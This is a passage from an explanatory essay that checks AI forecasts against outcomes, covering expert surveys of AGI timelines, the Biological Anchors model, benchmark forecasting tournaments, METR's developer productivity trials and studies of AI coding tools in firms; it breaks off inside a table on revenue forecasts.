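The 2040 date depends heavily on who replied. People at the AGI conferences supplied 42% of the responses, and the pooled median is the same as theirs. The other three groups gave 2048 or 2050. Müller and Bostrom also excluded answers of "never", which 28 respondents gave for the 90% date, so 2075 is earlier than it would be with those answers included.

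Another audience had been much more pessimistic a few years before. Müller and Bostrom obtained the unpublished results of a poll at a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research. The poll asked for the earliest date at which machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 41% said more than fifty years and another 41% said never. Simulating every aspect of human intelligence is a higher bar, which explains some of the difference. Still, a reader who knew only the published predictions would not have guessed that four-fifths of such an audience thought human-level AI was more than fifty years away or would never arrive.

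### A forecast from computing power

In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) concluded from case studies that models are better than expert judgement. The most influential model of AI timelines is "Biological Anchors", which Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, published in 2020. Scott Alexander's later review on his blog Astral Codex Ten, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, explains how the model works and where it seems to have gone wrong.

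Cotra began by estimating the amount of computation needed to train an AI system that could transform the economy. Nobody knows this number, so she weighted several guesses from biology. One was that the system would need about as much computing capacity as a human brain. She then projected how much computation developers would be able to use, which depends on how much they spend, how much computation a dollar buys, and how quickly better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given result. Multiplying these together gives "effective" computation, and such a system becomes feasible when effective computation reaches the required amount.

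If effective computation grows at a steady rate, the waiting time is

$$t = \frac{\ln(R/C)}{\ln(h \times a)}$$

where *R* is the computation required, *C* is the computation in today's largest training run, *h* is the yearly growth in physical computation and *a* is the yearly gain from better algorithms. In 2020 the largest well-known run, for the language model GPT-3, had used about 10²³ arithmetic operations. Suppose AGI needs 10³³, ten billion times as many (an invented figure). The waiting time would then be:

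| | Algorithms improve 1.3-fold a year | Algorithms improve 3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Physical computation grows 3.6-fold a year | 15 years | 10 years |
| Physical computation grows 1.5-fold a year | 34 years | 15 years |

Cotra's full model was more complicated and produced a probability for each year, with a median in the early 2050s. But the simple version shows how heavily the forecast depends on progress in algorithms. Underestimating that progress makes the predicted date five years too late when companies are rapidly building data centres and 19 years too late when they are not.

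Cotra's least accurate input was her estimate of algorithmic progress. Astral Codex Ten draws on a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared the assumptions of Cotra's model and a later version of it with data from the research group Epoch AI. Cotra was close on the growth in spending and the falling price of computation, so she more or less foresaw the data-centre boom, but she left out that companies would train their models for longer. She assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, while Epoch AI's estimate was 200%. Over ten years, an annual gain of 30% makes each unit of computation 14 times as useful, and an annual gain of 200% makes it 59,000 times as useful.

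Cotra had warned her readers about this number, writing that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. Her chief source was a study of AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012. It found that the computation needed to match AlexNet's performance halved every 16 months, a gain of about 68% a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark but not at a system that nobody has built. Later research found that algorithms in fact improve faster on hard, unsolved tasks than on easy ones such as matching AlexNet, where researchers have already made most of the simple improvements. Even the unadjusted AlexNet figure would have been far too low.

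Astral Codex Ten calls Cotra's date about twenty years too late. That judgment compares her date with what forecasters believe now, since AGI hasn't arrived under any agreed definition. Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022. Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which allowed for AI speeding up AI research, moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Data since 2020 can be used to check how fast computation grows, but not how much of it AGI needs. If the requirement is much higher than Cotra guessed, or if computation alone isn't enough, the 2050s could still be right or even too early.

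The model did make it possible to find and correct a specific error five years later, which nobody could do with Minsky's "generation". Sarma and colleagues also count trends in computation among the inputs with real predictive value, but they want independent teams to stress-test these models the way other researchers test climate models.

### Long-range forecasts on other subjects

Evidence from other fields might show whether experts can predict events decades ahead. People often cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* to argue that experts can't. A page from Long Now, a foundation that promotes long-term thinking, repeats the popular version of its finding, that pundits predict no better than a "dart-throwing chimp".

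Tetlock himself rejects that summary. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2024), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues explain that the experts in the book did better than chance, though they struggled to beat well-informed people from other fields and simple rules based on how often such events had happened before. The book's main forecasts covered one to five years, so it contained no direct evidence on longer ones.

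The 2024 study uses forecasts that Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997, when he asked forecasters for the chance of certain events within 5, 10 and 25 years. By 2022 all the outcomes were known. One set of questions was about which countries would openly become nuclear powers. The other, used only in 1997, was about which national borders would change. The table gives average Brier scores over all three periods.

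| Topic | Specialists | Other forecasters | Same average probability every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 | about 0.08 |
| Changed borders | 0.097 | 0.092 | about 0.13 |

The last column is a demanding benchmark, because it assumes that someone knew in advance how often these events would happen. Both groups beat it. The specialists were clearly better than the rest on nuclear weapons but had no advantage on borders, where errors grew two and a half times as fast with longer forecasts.

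The study is small, and Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge its flaws. Only four of the 13 forecasters in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 counted as nuclear specialists. The forecasters answered quickly, on a scale with ten-percentage-point steps, and 65% of their answers were zero. Tetlock also chose topics that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance.

It is therefore decent evidence that some people can forecast 25 years ahead, but it doesn't easily apply to AGI. A nuclear specialist in 1988 could study countries that had already built bombs and count how many others had tried. AGI forecasters have no comparable cases to study. AI has also changed much faster than national borders do.

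### Whether old failures discredit present forecasts

The case for distrusting these forecasts is that the forecaster's situation has hardly changed since 1957. Armstrong and Sotala list the conditions in which experts tend to judge well, such as repeated tasks and quick feedback, and a forecast of the first human-level AI meets almost none of them. Simon based his forecast on the speed of recent research and on programs that could already prove theorems and play a fair game of checkers. A 1982 *Fortune* article that Muehlhauser quotes called this kind of inference the "first-step fallacy", the belief that success with a simple system is the first step towards an intelligent one. Simon made it even though he knew as much about AI as anyone alive. A company leader who names a year for AGI today can point to much better machines, but is often making the same kind of inference.

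However, the failed predictions come from a few people whom later writers remember because they were wrong. Most of Michie's respondents in 1972 expected human-level AI to take more than twenty years, and the field became more cautious soon afterwards. Forecasters today can also measure things that Simon could only guess at, such as the growth of computation. The most careful of the long-range models went wrong by predicting slower progress than occurred.

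It is also illogical to dismiss a forecast because earlier ones failed, because a technology that arrives late has the same record of failed predictions beforehand as one that never arrives. In 1990 a sceptic could have pointed out that a computer chess champion was 23 years overdue, but Deep Blue beat the world champion seven years later.

The old failures are a good reason to distrust confident dates based on an expert's impression and to use wider intervals, but a much weaker reason to move the whole forecast later. To justify a later forecast, a sceptic needs to explain what today's systems lack and why supplying it will take a long time. Some sceptics in the 1960s did this for the systems of their day. Shannon argued in 1961 that pattern recognition and translation might need a different type of computer, in which no single component had a simple, describable function. The philosopher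 Hubert Dreyfus published a detailed critique of AI methods in 1965, which Muehlhauser judged largely correct fifty years later. Muehlhauser thinks that with less than 15 hours of study in the 1960s he might have believed Simon and Minsky, but that with more than 40 he would probably have sided with the doubters. He admits that he can't be sure, because he already knew what had happened.

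## Forecasts of what AI systems can do, checked against results

Forecasts of particular abilities, such as folding laundry or reaching a certain score on a maths test, can be checked much sooner than forecasts of AGI. Since 2016, several groups have collected such forecasts and compared them with what happened. AI systems often did better than forecasters expected, especially in mathematics, and most of the large errors were underestimates, unlike Simon's and Minsky's.

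### The 32 milestones of 2016

AI Impacts' 2016 survey of 352 researchers covered 32 tasks as well as high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The tasks included folding laundry, writing a high-school history essay and beating the best players of the video game Angry Birds. For each task, respondents estimated how many years it would take until there was a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that one of the best-funded laboratories could build an AI system to do it within a year if it chose to.

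In February 2023 an analyst scored the median answers and posted the results on an online forum. The analyst counted 10 of the 32 tasks as achieved by AI, while the researchers had expected about nine by then. The analyst also shifted all the dates and scored them again to see whether more or less optimism would have improved the score.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| The researchers' own dates | 0.21 |
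| Every wait 1.2 times as long | 0.25 |
| Every wait 1.5 times as long | 0.26 |
| Every wait shorter by a factor of 1.2 | 0.24 |
| Every wait shorter by a factor of 1.5 | 0.29 |
| 50% for every task | 0.25 |

So the researchers were about right on the overall speed of progress. They were much less successful at telling which tasks would come first. Someone who knew only that they expected nine successes out of 32, and so gave every task a 28% chance, would have scored 0.22. The analyst treated 24 of the tasks as 10% forecasts, and AI had achieved six of these, mostly tasks involving language or computer code. Progress in games and robotics was slower than expected. (The scoring rounded most forecasts down to 10%, 50% or 90%, which probably made the researchers look slightly worse than they were.)

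The score also depends on some debatable verdicts. The analyst first published a score of 0.19, then changed two verdicts after a reader's comments, deciding that AI had not beaten the very best players of the video game StarCraft but could explain its moves in a computer game. Only the second change affected the score. The StarCraft forecast counted as 50%, which scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens. The forecast for explaining moves counted as 10%, so its penalty rose from tiny to large when the verdict changed.

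Alexander (2023), in *Through a Glass Darkly*, graded the same list separately. Unlike the forum scoring, he counted writing a good history essay as achieved, and he compared each outcome with the researchers' median date. Six of their dates were too early and six were too late. Angry Birds was the only task AI had still not achieved by the date the researchers were 90% sure it would. Nine of the tasks still open when he wrote had median dates in 2026, so a new count could be less even.

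### Test scores a year ahead

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid for forecasts of the best AI scores on four benchmarks. Between 60 and 70 people took part through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. For each benchmark, they gave probability distributions for the best score as of 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The table shows their central forecasts for 30 June 2022.

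| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition maths problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (recognising images altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. In a talk that year, *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, Steinhardt (2022) described progress on MATH as much faster than predicted.

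The exact size of the MATH error was partly due to luck. The 50.3% score came from a model called Minerva, whose developers announced the result on the day the forecasts fell due. The previous best score was about 7%, so if the announcement had come one day later, the forecasters would have looked too optimistic. But they had not expected a score above 50% until June 2025, so AI would still have reached that level three years ahead of their forecast. A second group of forecasters, whom Steinhardt chose for their good record and paid by the hour, had put the chance of a score that high by 2026 at only about 25%.

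Steinhardt had also expected slower progress, and he thought most AI researchers would have done worse than the contestants. He therefore published his own forecasts in July 2022 for June 2023. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the best MATH score that June was 69.6%. He had given a 41% chance to a score that low or lower, so the result was near the middle of his distribution. His forecast for MMLU was slightly too low but also reasonable. The Metaculus crowd had made very similar forecasts, which he judged a little better than his own.

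The Hypermind forecasters had a month's more information than Steinhardt but missed badly on MMLU again. They did well on MATH this time, with a narrower range that still contained the result. One participant suggested that showing current scores on the platform might have lowered uninformed forecasters' estimates.

These comparisons rest on only two results, and Steinhardt was grading himself. They also depend on the questions' rules. A few weeks after the deadline, another paper reported that GPT-4 scored 84.3% on MATH when it could run code. That result would not have counted even before the deadline, because the question assumed no access to a calculator. A forecaster could have expected that kind of progress and still have been right to answer 70%.

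### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute organised a much larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, between June and October 2022. It brought together 169 superforecasters and domain experts to answer 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of forecasting and discussion. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made others' forecasts more accurate.

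By mid-2025, the answers to 38 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI outcomes that happened.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
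| The score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** |

The Olympiad is a yearly contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, and AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. If each group's figure is treated as a single forecast, the Brier scores are

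$$\text{Experts: } (0.086 - 1)^2 = 0.835 \qquad \text{Superforecasters: } (0.023 - 1)^2 = 0.955$$

Both Brier scores are far worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have received. The logarithmic scores are 2.45 for the experts and 3.77 for the superforecasters. The experts assigned the outcome 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, which is only modest evidence that they understood the subject better.

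Multiplying the ratios for all four outcomes gives about 65 to one in the experts' favour, but that overstates their advantage because anyone who underestimated language models would have missed several outcomes for the same reason.

The superforecasters underestimated progress on MATH partly because they missed a recent result. Steinhardt found that in the first stage they gave only a 5% chance to a score above 55% in 2024, though Minerva had reached 50% by the time most of them answered. The AI experts' first forecasts were much higher, perhaps because they had already heard about the result. The superforecasters raised their forecasts in the later stages but stayed below the experts.

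Across all 38 questions, however, the superforecasters and the domain experts were about equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute found a gap of 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament, which could easily be due to chance. The experts had no overall advantage even on questions in their own fields.

The climate questions help explain why the experts did better on AI but not overall. Both groups expected too much progress on climate, and the experts expected more than the superforecasters.

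| Outcome in 2024 | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kilogram | $3.50 | $4.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, in millions of tonnes a year | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

Experts in AI and in climate technology were both more optimistic about their own technology than the generalists were. That optimism made the AI experts' forecasts more accurate than the generalists' and the climate experts' forecasts less accurate. So the AI results don't show that AI experts are better forecasters in general. They may just have shared an optimism common among professionals, in a period when it happened to be right about AI, but two fields are too few to tell.

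The tournament's participants beat a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. But the average participant did no better than a simple rule that predicted no change, or one that continued the current trend. Many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that moved slowly, and such rules do well on these. Predicting no change must have gone badly wrong on the AI benchmarks, but those were a small share of the questions.

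The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's forecast. It probably beat the no-change rule, though the evidence for this is weak, but it did not beat trend extrapolation.

The organisers had hoped to learn whose views on long-term risks deserved more trust, but they found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100. This supports Sarma and colleagues' caution about using short-term success to choose between long-term forecasts. More results will come in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

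### Five benchmarks in 2025

Forecasts made around the end of 2024 for the end of 2025 did considerably better. They come from a survey by the AI Digest, which recruited people through its newsletter and social media. Epoch AI analysed the results together with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

The 421 respondents chose to take part and were not typical of AI researchers. About three-quarters reported some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030, 12 years before the 50% date in the AI Impacts survey of December 2024.

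| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result | 80% intervals that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (professional cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
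| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |

(RE-Bench has its own scale, on which 0 is the starting program's performance and 1 is the level set by human experts.)

The medians for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. The median was 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified, 20 points too low on Cybench, and about 13 points too low on OSWorld. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when the result stood at 66.3%, but later corrected the result to 72.6%. The share of intervals in the table may still reflect the older figure.

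Respondents could also give 80% intervals, and between 127 and 149 of them did so for each benchmark. About 81% of all the intervals contained the result, which is close to perfect calibration. The intervals did worst on Cybench, where 30% missed. The overall figure is limited evidence of good calibration, because the hundreds of intervals were tested against only five outcomes.

The FrontierMath median was accurate because two errors cancelled out, which is also how Gneiting and colleagues' three students produced a good combined record. During the survey, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best reported score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards. Epoch AI measured o3's score at only 18.7%, so respondents who relied on OpenAI's figure started too high.

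SWE-bench Verified is the clearest case of too much optimism. The median forecast was 88%, and the actual score fell short of it. The models Epoch AI tested had solved only 87% of the problems between them, so a single model would have had to solve more than all of them together to reach the forecast. Some respondents had argued, sensibly, that benchmark scores rise quickly to the maximum once they start climbing, and that AI companies were training their models specifically for this test.

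RE-Bench also has weaknesses. The final score of 1.13 comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and other leading models that were untested might have done better. Some respondents, probably without checking, forecast scores above 1.82, which is roughly the highest possible average according to the information in the survey.

The survey also included yes/no questions about whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models could be. The company did so in three areas. The median respondent had given a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Their average Brier score was 0.26, about what they would have got by answering 50% each time. A fourth question, on persuasion, had no result because OpenAI removed the category. Respondents' forecasts of AI companies' revenue and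 public concern about AI were also very inaccurate.

People who expected HLMI by 2030 gave higher forecasts on FrontierMath than the rest, but the difference in the two groups' accuracy over the five benchmarks was small enough to be due to chance. People can agree about next year's scores and still disagree by decades about HLMI if they disagree about what the benchmarks measure. Epoch AI points out that RE-Bench consists of tidy tasks with quick feedback, unlike real AI research.

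### Why counts made before a deadline lean one way

The AI Digest waited until the end of 2025 to score its survey. Many comparisons score forecasts before the forecast period ends, so they have the same bias as early tallies of yes/no questions and make forecasters appear to underestimate the pace of AI progress more than they do.

Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives her median for the best score on each of ten benchmarks at the end of 2026. Five of the results will turn out higher than her medians and five lower. An AI system can prove a median too low at any time, but only the end of the year can prove one too high. A running count might look like this:

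| Date of the count | Shown to be too slow | Shown to be too fast | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of March | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| End of June | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| End of September | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| End of December | 5 | 5 | 0 |

In September a journalist could truthfully report that every settled forecast had been too slow, and readers would conclude that the forecaster didn't understand AI, even though her record would be balanced by January. To judge her fairly in September, the journalist would have to count all ten forecasts and ask how many she had expected AI to have passed by then.

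The second round of the AI Impacts survey asked about the same 32 tasks again in the summer of 2022, and Alexander graded the answers the next year. He found that AI had already achieved nine of the tasks, all before the median forecast date. But the earliest median date for any task was 2024, so none of these forecasts could yet have turned out too optimistic.

Alexander had better evidence that the 2022 respondents' forecasts were too late. The respondents had given eight of the nine completed tasks less than a 10% chance of being completed as early as they were. If the forecasts had been calibrated, only about three of the 32 tasks should ever have been completed that early. This comparison includes all the tasks, so the timing of the count doesn't distort it. ChatGPT appeared about three months after the survey and, in the judges' view, completed five tasks that the median forecasts had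 placed four to ten years away.

Some of the 2022 errors were about what AI had already done. An AI system had beaten leading poker players in 2019, and all three judges accepted that as meeting the poker milestone. The 2022 respondents still expected the milestone to take until 2027, although the 2016 respondents had forecast 2019.

Someone who scores forecasts too early can also mistake an open question for a settled one. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster reviews ten predictions for 2026 with five months of the year left. By early March, the prediction about software tasks already looked too cautious. Later, after a run of news about AI proving theorems, the forecaster decided that another prediction, that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal, had failed, but on closer inspection that case was more ambiguous.

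The timing of the count affects the tournament's Olympiad question too. Participants forecast the year of the first gold medal, so the question had an answer by mid-2025 only because AI had already succeeded. The MATH and MMLU questions are fairer tests because participants forecast scores for a particular year.

An early count is still good evidence if the error is already large. A benchmark's best score can't fall, so a forecast that is 60 points too low in September will be at least 60 points too low in December. The problem is counting how many forecasts were too slow, especially if some missed by very little.

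### Forecasts for the end of 2026

The standing panel LEAP has made several forecasts for the end of 2026 that AI systems reached or approached long before the deadline. In a survey from 20 November to 20 December 2025, its members forecast the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert forecast 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, and under the question's rules the 2026 result can't now be lower than that.

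An expert who said 14% was therefore at least 19 points too low, and a model had reached the score expected for 2030 about five years early. But a reader of the Institute's report pointed out how few problems were involved. GPT-5.2 scored 33% by solving five problems out of 15. Each of the four best earlier models had solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. The forecast was clearly wrong, but four extra problems are an unreliable measure of how much better the new model was.

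In the spring of 2026, LEAP asked about the time horizon at an 80% success rate, a measure published by the evaluation organisation METR. A time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that an AI system can complete at a given success rate. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest horizon at 80% was 1.5 hours.

| Group | Median forecast for the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
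| Experts | 3.4 hours |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours |
| General public | 3 hours |

On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. As the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes, more than seven months of the year remained. The result was already above the public's median forecast for the end of December. The experts' median was only 18 minutes above the result, and the superforecasters' was 24 minutes above it.

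The superforecasters, whose forecasts for AI were low in the 2022 tournament, gave a 50% chance that AI would manage eight-hour tasks by 2028. The median expert gave the same odds for 2030, and the public gave them for 2037. Superforecasters may therefore not always be more cautious about AI than experts.

The broadest recent comparison is *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), which reviewed 18 months of forecasts in October 2026. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and is a member of LEAP, concluded that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. He suggests that if these leaders said something would happen in six months, one should have expected it in six to 18 months.

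His own forecasts are useful because he published them with the results. In 2025 he told LEAP that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was higher than most of the panel expected. AI systems had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He forecast a score of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026, but he reports that the score was already 53% at the end of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's figure for GPT-5.2 was 33%, so the two figures may be based on different sets of problems. He did better on the time horizon. He predicted six hours by the end of 2026, and that forecast still seemed on course in October.

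Todd counts three formal forecasts within his intervals and two that were much too slow. He scored forecasts for the end of 2026 in October, so the three results could still change, and it would have been hard to tell whether any forecast was too fast. The two misses are too large for the remaining weeks to reverse. His verdict on "almost everyone" is well supported for mathematics and programming tests. It is weaker as a ranking of groups, because the groups answered different questions and he chose which public statements by company leaders to include.

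The two maths forecasts in this record also show how quickly a successful forecast can become outdated. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was within a percentage point of the result. Anyone who then assumed that scores would keep rising by a similar number of points a year would have expected about 80% at the end of 2026, but AI had passed that by September.

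### An open problem in mathematics

Benchmark questions have known answers, so a high score doesn't prove that an AI system can discover anything new. Forecasters have also estimated when AI would solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve. According to Todd, the median researcher in the AI Impacts survey of December 2024 did not expect AI to solve a major open problem until about 2054. His example is a Millennium Prize Problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars.

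LEAP's experts were less pessimistic a year later. Their median forecast was a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. However, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* asked whether AI would solve such a problem or "substantially assist" in solving one, which is easier to achieve. The experts also disagreed widely, with a quarter of them giving at least a 50% chance by 2030 and another quarter giving 10% or less.

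AI systems began to produce notable results on open problems in 2026. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports that in May an internal OpenAI model disproved a well-known geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős. In July a mathematician at Anthropic announced that the company's Claude Fable model had found a counterexample to another long-standing conjecture. Many of the mathematicians interviewed for the article still expected AI to assist them rather than replace them, at least for now.

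In early September, OpenAI claimed that its models had solved the Millennium Prize Problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. RTVI's *Осталось пять «задач тысячелетия»*, a Russian news report, adds that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic published different but closely related results at almost the same time. In October, OpenAI claimed solutions to hundreds of other open problems.

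Mathematicians have not yet validated the Navier–Stokes result, and Todd says that formal validation could take several years. If the result holds up, the median date in the December 2024 survey was 28 years too late. The median alone doesn't show how badly the researchers did, because a respondent who had put 15% on the years up to 2026 would have made a much better forecast than one who had put 1% there.

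Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who came close, for a July 2025 forecast that the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy". Todd had given a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by December 2027. He had expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known solutions and having original ideas.

If mathematicians accept the proof in time, the Brier penalty will be 0.86 for Todd's forecast and 0.81 for the LEAP experts' 10%. If they find a fatal error and nobody else succeeds by the end of 2027, Todd's penalty will be less than 0.005 and the experts' will be 0.01.

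## Forecasts of AI's effects on work, business and society

Before AI with higher test scores changes how a company or profession works, people have to pay for it, learn to use it, check its output and reorganise the rest of the job around it. Forecasters of these effects have to predict all of this as well as the technology. They have overestimated how much time AI would save programmers and how much it would worry the public, but greatly underestimated how much AI companies would earn.

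### A trial with experienced programmers

In the first half of 2025 METR, the organisation that measures time horizons, ran a randomised trial to find out how much time AI saves programmers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes how 16 programmers completed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, in large open-source projects. They had contributed to their projects for five years on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

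The programmers listed their tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip for each task then decided whether they could use AI on it. Because they had defined the tasks before the flip, AI could not distort the result by changing what they chose to do. When they could use AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of the time.

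The trial measured the change in working time:

$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time with AI forbidden}} - 1$$

METR described the study in detail to experts in economics and machine learning, offered them money for accuracy, and asked them to predict the result. In the table below, a negative result means that AI saved time, and the last column shows what each figure would mean for a task that takes two hours without AI.

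| Source of the figure | Change in time | A two-hour task would take |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% | 73 minutes |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% | 74 minutes |
| Programmers' forecast before the tasks | −24% | 91 minutes |
| Programmers' own estimate afterwards | −20% | 96 minutes |
| **Measured result** | **+19%** | **143 minutes** |

AI slowed the programmers down, and they didn't notice. They predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest (the correlation with actual times was about 0.6), so their mistake was specific to AI. The experts may have relied on earlier experiments, two of which had found that AI sped up programming by 21% and 56%, but on artificial tasks.

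Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The programmers knew their projects so well that AI had little to add. The projects were large and complicated, and much of the knowledge needed to work on them was unwritten. AI's suggestions were also unreliable, and the programmers accepted fewer than 44% of them. The last explanation is that the programmers were overconfident in AI. When the coin flip allowed them to use it, they usually chose to, even where it slowed them down.

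The study had only 16 people, so the true slowdown could have been anywhere from about 2% to 39%. Becker and colleagues also warn against applying the result to programmers who are new to a project or starting a small one, because AI may well help them. But the experts had been told about the projects and the programmers' experience, so the unusual setting doesn't excuse their forecasts.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the returning programmers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones took 4% less. Neither result rules out a small slowdown. The interval for the returning programmers runs from 38% less time to 9% more, and the time saving that machine-learning experts had forecast for the older tools is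 at the very edge of it.

The new figures probably understate the benefit, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks in case the coin flip forbade AI. One participant completed none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which may have put people off. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside analysis of the data, estimated that AI saved 6% of the time overall and 12% on tasks that the programmers had expected it to shorten substantially. If they held back mostly tasks of that kind, the overall estimate would be too low.

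METR believes that AI was probably helping such programmers more by early 2026 than a year before, but it calls its data very weak evidence of how much. People's own estimates are much larger. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, which would mean 67% less time. The median answers about the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times as much, depending on the question's wording. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for extra tasks that are quick but not very important, such as building an interactive chart of their data.

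METR suspects that even the answers about value are too high. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. Its own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample may also over-represent enthusiasts.

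### More code, but little more software

Even when AI saves programmers time, their companies may not produce much more. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 companies, comparing those that had adopted AI coding tools with those that had not yet. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* gives the main figures for AI agents, which can carry out several steps of a task on their own. After companies introduced them, programmers produced 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more changes for review. The rate at which the companies finished planned tasks and features did not change by a statistically significant amount.

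Much of the gain disappeared during review, when other programmers check a change before it goes into the product. Reviewers asked for corrections almost twice as often. The time from submitting a change to accepting it rose by 49%, from about seven days to ten and a half (Hale, 2026, *AI agents are great at writing new code*).

Researchers at MIT and the Wharton School found a similar pattern among more than 100,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* reports that agents working alongside a programmer increased lines of code written by 741%, proposed changes by 65% and software releases by 20%. Someone who correctly forecast the increase in lines of code could still be badly wrong about the increase in releases.

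### Revenue, public concern and risk ratings

The AI Digest survey, whose respondents forecast 2025 benchmark results well, also had questions on revenue and public opinion. The revenue question was about the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting figure | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals that contained the result |
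|---|---|---|---|---|
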